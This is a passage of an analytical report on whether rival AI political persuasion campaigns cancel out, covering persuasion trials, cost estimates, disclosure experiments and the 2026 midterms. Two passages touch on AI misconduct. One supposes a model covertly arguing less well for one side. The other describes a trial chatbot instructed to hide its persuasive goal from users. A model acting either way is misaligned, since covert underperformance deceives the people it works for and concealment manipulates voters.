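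The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. When 43 of the debaters came back after practicing against the AI that had beaten them, they narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Without those limits, the AI replied almost instantly with 294 words, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, the number of checkable factual claims the AI made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone predicted the effect less well, and participants were largely unable to tell which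 claims were false.

If AI's advantage comes mainly from volume, giving AI to both sides removes much of it, since both can produce claims at the same speed. A side that got more of a voter's time would still gain. Tripling the number of claims was associated with about 4 extra points, and on the logarithmic scale that Hackenburg and colleagues use, doubling it would correspond to about 2.6. This estimate is rough because slowing the AI down changed more than the number of claims.

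Chen and colleagues' results also raise doubts about the mechanism. They found no overall benefit from telling models to rely on information, and conversations that emphasized sources and numbers more weren't noticeably more persuasive. They rated how prominent such evidence was rather than counting claims, so the two studies may have measured different things. Still, it is too early to conclude that a higher volume of claims generally makes AI more persuasive.

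Hackenburg and colleagues describe elections as contests of persuasion, but their debaters and AIs argued for the same positions in separate conversations. The 4.6 points are AI's advantage over the debaters when each speaks to a listener alone. A debater who spoke to the same person as the AI might reduce its effect by more or less than their separate scores suggest.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

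In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up. They found no sign that uneven dropout explained AI's remaining advantage over human persuaders.

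An earlier paper led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. At that rate of decline, only about 1% would have been left after five months, but the later follow-up found about 14%. As with the op-eds, most of the effect seems to disappear early, and a small remainder lasts much longer.

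For rival campaigns, the early loss of effect probably matters more than the part that lasts. A side whose AI talked to voters in the spring would have a point or two left by November, while an equally persuasive rival that talked to them in the last week might have ten or more. The part that lasts could favor whichever side holds more conversations over the year if the effects of repeated conversations add up, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question.

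### Paid participants and real audiences

These trials all paid participants, so they can't show how many voters would choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), a study of political dialogues with AI, drew submissions from under 10% of the qualified people on a recruitment platform. About a third of its participants dropped out between the first and second sessions, and women and Republicans were more likely to leave. If the parties' voters differ in their willingness to talk to an AI, two equally good chatbots won't reach equal audiences.

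Some evidence suggests that people find these conversations engaging once they have started, but it doesn't show how a campaign could get people to start one. Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* could collect their fee after two exchanges, but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes. Lin and colleagues' participants even knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

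In the op-ed study, Coppock and his co-authors roughly estimate that even a very successful op-ed reaches about 0.2% of American adults. If it changes the minds of 10% of those readers, national opinion moves by 0.02 percentage points. They warn that their estimates of the op-eds' effects may be an upper bound, partly because participants saw only one side, while newspapers often print opposing pieces together.

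The side that wins more agreement in AI conversations may not win more votes, because changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects of AI conversations on political behavior. But Hackenburg and colleagues, citing that work, note that effects on attitudes and behavior can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act.

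### When the same people hear two AIs

The most direct test of whether rival AI campaigns cancel out would have the same people talk to AI persuaders from both sides. No known trial has done this for votes or policy attitudes. The closest trials used factual questions and come from research on whether AI debates can help people judge what is true.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged whether a claim about the disease was true, questioned either one AI or two opposing AIs, and then judged the claim again. The single AI argued for a randomly chosen answer. When it argued for the wrong one, about half of the people who were initially right changed their minds. When it argued for the right one, about three-quarters of those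 who were initially wrong corrected their answer.

Fewer people switched with two opposing AIs. Among participants with mainstream views, 24% changed their answer, compared with 38% with a single AI. So the rival AIs weakened each other's influence, but they didn't cancel out. The share of correct answers rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with two AIs, but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found the same pattern with little-known scientific facts. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after two AIs argued, but didn't improve after only one AI argued.

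This resembles Chong and Druckman's finding that the stronger argument can win. But in these trials one side was factually correct, and both AIs in the COVID-19 study could cite reference sources. A choice between candidates has no correct answer, so it is less clear which side, if either, would have the advantage.

Testing this on political attitudes would require only a small addition to an existing experiment. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), some people talked aloud with an AI that argued that feminism had gone too far, and others with one that argued it hadn't gone far enough. Nobody heard both. A further group could talk to both AIs in random order. If the two effects subtract, opinion in that group would shift by the difference between them. It would shift by less if each AI reduced the other's effect by the same proportion, and by more if the better argument stopped the worse one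 from having an effect.

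## Cost, reach and unequal access to AI persuasion

Outside a trial, campaigns have to find people who will listen and pay to reach them. Whether two AI campaigns offset each other therefore depends partly on how much each side pays to persuade a voter and how many voters it can reach at that price.

### The cost of a persuaded voter

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that it costs $48 to $74 to persuade one voter with a chatbot and $100 with a video advertisement. Cost per persuaded voter is the money spent divided by the net number of people whose position changed. Both estimates build on an experiment in which a chatbot and a video of a teacher each argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and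 about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later.

Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading one person by dividing the cost of reaching someone by the chance of changing that person's mind. Political practitioners told them that unskippable YouTube advertisements cost about $50 per thousand viewings in the 2024 election, or 5 cents each. Participants in the experiment had to watch the video and pay attention, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would remain in the real world. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest, 1%, which reduces the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or one person in 2,000. At 5 cents a viewing, persuading one person would cost $100.

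For the chatbot, they bought Meta ads inviting people to chat. They spent $199.74 on ads and got 55 conversations. Each cost another 5 cents to run, bringing the total to $3.68 per conversation. They assumed that these conversations would have the full 5-point effect, so one person in 20 would change position, at a cost of $74 for each person who did. Offering people a dollar to chat lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a platform for paid survey participants, lowered it to $48.

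| Method | Share of survey effect kept | Cost per person reached | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | 1% | $0.05 | $100 |
| Video advertisement, experts' median (own calculation) | 14% | $0.05 | about $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid, through Meta | 100% | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, paid, through Meta | 100% | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid, through Prolific | 100% | $2.39 | $48 |

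The chatbot looks cheaper only because Chen and colleagues assumed it would keep 100% of its effect and the advertisement 1%. With the experts' median estimate instead, the advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter, a figure calculated here from theirs. If both methods kept the same share of their effect, the advertisement would be roughly 50 to 75 times cheaper. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may favor the chatbot, and they noticed that people recruited through Prolific were more willing to engage with it than those recruited through Meta.

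The $7 figure is probably too low for an election. The three-minute video was much longer than a typical campaign advertisement, and it argued for a policy rather than a candidate. Sides and colleagues estimate that television advertising in real elections costs $125 to $365 per vote, which is much closer to $100. Chatbots have since improved, but not enough to make much difference to a fifty-fold gap. In the August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, newer models had about one and a half times the effect of a short video on the same immigration question.

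Nearly all of the $3.68 went toward finding someone to talk to, and only 5 cents went toward the AI, so cheaper models would barely reduce the cost of persuading a voter this way. A campaign that can already reach many people, for example through a large list of supporters' friends or a popular app, would save much more than one with a cheaper model.

### Finding people who will talk to a chatbot

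Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, only 73, fewer than 1 in 100, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. This estimate may be too high, because people respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 persuaded voters.

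Vendors of AI texting report similar numbers. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR in *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) that the company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. He also said that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. If this seller's figures are accurate, only 0.5% to 2% of recipients have a long conversation. If 1% of the people on a list talk to the bot and it moves them by 10 points, average opinion across the list moves by 0.1 points.

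Voters may also be getting harder to reach. Many have begun to ignore campaign texts, and Apple has introduced features that can filter them out of the main inbox, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*.

These low response rates fit Simon and Altay's argument in *Don't Panic Yet* that scarce attention limits AI's influence on elections. They add that even when voters notice a message, their party loyalties, social ties and economic circumstances influence them more. US campaigns spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 election cycle, but Simon and Altay cite numerous studies finding that political advertising has limited effects. In one, researchers removed political advertisements from participants' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on their turnout or their opinions of the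 candidates.

That experiment is weaker evidence against AI persuasion than it looks, because it removed both parties' advertisements, which may have been offsetting each other.

Limited reach is a good reason to expect AI campaigns to have small effects, but not to expect those effects to be equal. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average. If so, rivals are more likely to differ in reach than in persuasiveness. But this compares individual pieces of content, and whole campaigns are probably closer to each other, as the two parties' television advertising usually is.

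### Telling voters what the chatbot is for

Disclosure rules could also reduce the effect of each conversation. In late July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They told everyone that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation. One group got no further information, a second saw a prominent label reading "AI-generated content", and a third saw the label, the chatbot's persuasive goal and its actual instructions, including one to hide that goal.

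Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the first group, 13.1 in the second and 6.3 in the third. The label alone made no meaningful difference, probably because 98% to 99% of participants in every group realized they were talking to an AI. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI, and NPR reports that campaigns in California and North Dakota must do so in their first message. Neither rule, as described, requires disclosing the information that reduced persuasion in the trial.

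The trial can't show which part of the fuller disclosure mattered. Some participants may have reacted mainly to learning that the chatbot was instructed to conceal its purpose, in which case an honest campaign would lose less from disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which AI had already proved persuasive, and they tested only one model with one set of instructions.

If both campaigns disclosed their intent, their effects would shrink, and so would the gap between them. If only one did, its chatbot could have an effect of about 6 points, compared with about 13 for an equally good chatbot from the other campaign. A disclosure rule would need to apply to both campaigns to preserve the balance between them.

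Campaigns that use AI may also lose goodwill. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. People in both countries found contact by AI less acceptable than contact by a human and trusted the organization behind it less. A campaign might therefore decide not to copy a rival's chatbot even if it could afford to.

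### Conversational AI in the 2026 midterms

Both parties used AI persuaders in the 2026 midterms. In most of the texting operations NPR described in July, a person wrote the first message and AI took over when the voter replied. Experts told NPR that Republicans were adopting AI faster. Santalucia said Democratic campaigns were more hesitant about new technology, and the Republican strategist Eric Wilson suggested AI's effects on jobs and the environment made it less attractive to Democrats. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, a company that works for progressives, said the risks of AI texting outweighed the benefits because a bot could give false information or say something horrific in the candidate's voice.

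Adoption is hard to count because many campaigns don't want to admit to using the technology. Convos makes chatbots that learn from a candidate's website and past remarks, according to Deseret News (2026). The company told NPR that it worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that target.

Democrats have used AI too. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that Ace Parsi, the Democratic candidate in an uphill race against Representative Riley Moore in West Virginia, used AI chatbots to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) lists companies on both sides that were building AI tools, including a Republican firm that used AI to create hundreds of versions of an advertisement and two progressive startups that offered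 to generate advertisements automatically.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how these conversations affect votes. Vendors count replies and measure message lengths, which show that some voters engaged but not that they changed their minds. A voter who texts a bot for hours may already support the candidate or enjoy arguing with the bot.

### Advantages that a rival may not match

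If one party adopts AI persuasion an election earlier than the other, it has an advantage until the other catches up. Even if their efforts offset each other in the long run, that would not change the result of an election held in the meantime. But with conversation rates around 1%, an early lead in AI texting probably made little difference in most 2026 races.

Money can buy more conversations, up to a point. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would cost about $4 million at the prices Chen and colleagues paid, which a presidential campaign could easily afford. After that, a richer campaign would run short of people willing to talk before it ran short of money, and its poorer rival could try to reach many of the same people.

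Better testing might create a more lasting advantage. AI texting systems record what voters care about, which can help campaigns choose later messages. A campaign could also randomly assign voters to hear different arguments and survey them afterwards. With 25,000 conversations split between two arguments, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 2 points in support if everyone answered. Finding out which kinds of voters respond is harder, because in a group one-tenth that size the same test could reliably detect only differences of at least 5 or 6 points. Large campaigns and vendors with many clients would therefore learn more than small ones. Simon and Altay are skeptical that AI targeting has accomplished much so far, but Kalla and Broockman's results with Working America suggest that large experiments can help a campaign choose its audience.

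In some contests, only one side campaigns seriously. Candidates for school boards and city councils rarely have high-powered consultants, as Louis DeSipio, an expert in electoral politics, notes in UC Irvine's *New California platform uses AI to help campaigns better reach voters* (2026). If only one candidate uses AI to contact voters, no rival AI campaign offsets the effect. Messages also tend to work better in obscure races like these than in a presidential race.

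The same cheap tools could also reduce the advantage of well-funded campaigns. AI texting lets a campaign talk to far more voters than its staff and volunteers could, which most helps candidates with few of either. DeSipio thinks AI could help newcomers learn about a district before deciding whether to run. AI's effect on local races will depend on whether it helps a campaign that already goes unanswered reach more voters or lets the opponent answer for the first time. Even *Don't Panic Yet*, which generally plays down AI's influence, lists unequal access to digital tools among the more pressing threats to fair elections.

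### The companies behind the models

Even two campaigns with the same budget and the same access to AI depend on companies that decide what their models will argue. So far, models have mostly argued the positions they were assigned. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots did so in every conversation in August and in all but one in November, in which Claude discussed both sides instead.

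An AI company could change this by refusing to work for one side, which might then have to use a less persuasive model. Going by the November averages, which are imprecise, a campaign that had to switch from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Grok 4 would lose more than a third of its effect. A company could also make its model argue slightly less well for one side. That campaign might not notice, because it can't compare its own conversations with its opponent's.

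Companies have even more influence through their own chatbots because users start the conversations themselves, which avoids the low response rates that limit a campaign's bot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics, and that these conversations can shift their views. If a popular chatbot favored one party, the other party couldn't cancel the effect by buying access to the same model. It would have to reach the same users in some other way, or hope that a rival chatbot with a similar audience leaned the other way.

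Campaigns are trying to gain some of this influence. Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that recruits candidates, told Marketplace (*Candidates campaign for AI attention*, 2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines leads the team behind a system called CampSight, so this claim too comes from someone with a product to promote. If the claim is even partly true, the candidates who first learn to influence chatbots will have an advantage with a larger audience than any texting campaign can reach.

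Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give AI companies less control over campaigns. A company can't withdraw or alter a copy that a campaign already has, although it may have built a slant into the model during training. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so a campaign refused by a major company could still use a model that persuades well.

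It is less clear how much a lag of some months reduces a model's persuasiveness. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only about as persuasive as a short campaign advertisement, so chatbots gained their lead over advertisements within months. But the later chatbots also wrote more than twice as many words, which may explain part of the improvement. In November, Gemini 3 was the newest of the four models but only the third most persuasive. A slightly older model with good instructions could therefore match a newer one. However, open-weight models do not give a campaign the audience of a popular chatbot.

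### Opponents who take turns

Rivals with identical tools and equal reach do not necessarily return public opinion to where it started. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model of two elites who alternate in power. In each period, the elite in power can pay to change the share of the public that supports a policy, and it needs the support of at least half the public to get the policy it wants. The two elites always want opposite policies, but which policy each one wants can change from one period to the next. Both face the same costs, which rise disproportionately with the number of people they shift.

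An elite will pay to overturn a majority only if the policy is worth more to it than the cost. Kunievsky defines the largest shift worth paying for, Δ, by *c*(Δ) = *H*, where *c* is the cost of a shift and *H* is the value of getting the preferred policy. If support is at least Δ away from one half, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock" region, the next elite will not try to shift it.

Suppose a policy is worth 1 unit and shifting a share *x* of the public costs 25*x*² units. Shifting 20% of the public then costs 1 unit, so Δ is 20 points. Elite A is in power, 55% of the public supports A's preferred policy, and elite B governs next. If A does nothing, B can lower support to 50% for about 0.06 units and get the policy it prefers. If A raises support to 70%, undoing that would cost B the policy's full value, so B leaves support there.

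Raising support by 15 points costs A about 0.56 units. If A has a 90% chance of still wanting the same policy next period, and values next period at 90% of this one, the protection is worth 0.81 units. That is more than the cost, so A pays it, and opinion settles at 70% even though B has equally good persuasion technology.

Cheaper persuasion can remove this protection. If the cost falls to 3*x*², moving even half the public costs only 0.75 units, so B can profitably overturn any majority. A no longer gains by building a large one, so it leaves support at 55%. B then reduces support to 50% if it wants the opposite policy. In Kunievsky's simulations over many periods, low costs also push the public towards an even split, where whoever is in power can get the policy it wants at little cost. At higher costs, opinion can stay far from an even split for a long time.

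In this theoretical model, elites take turns, and the party out of power can't respond until its turn comes, whereas election campaigns usually compete at the same time. The model also assumes that opinion stays where the last elite left it, but experiments have found that most of an AI's persuasive effect disappears within months. If opinion drifted back by itself, A would have to keep paying to hold support at 70%, and locking in a majority would be less attractive. The model is therefore more relevant to governments that shape opinion over years in office than to two campaigns competing in the same election.
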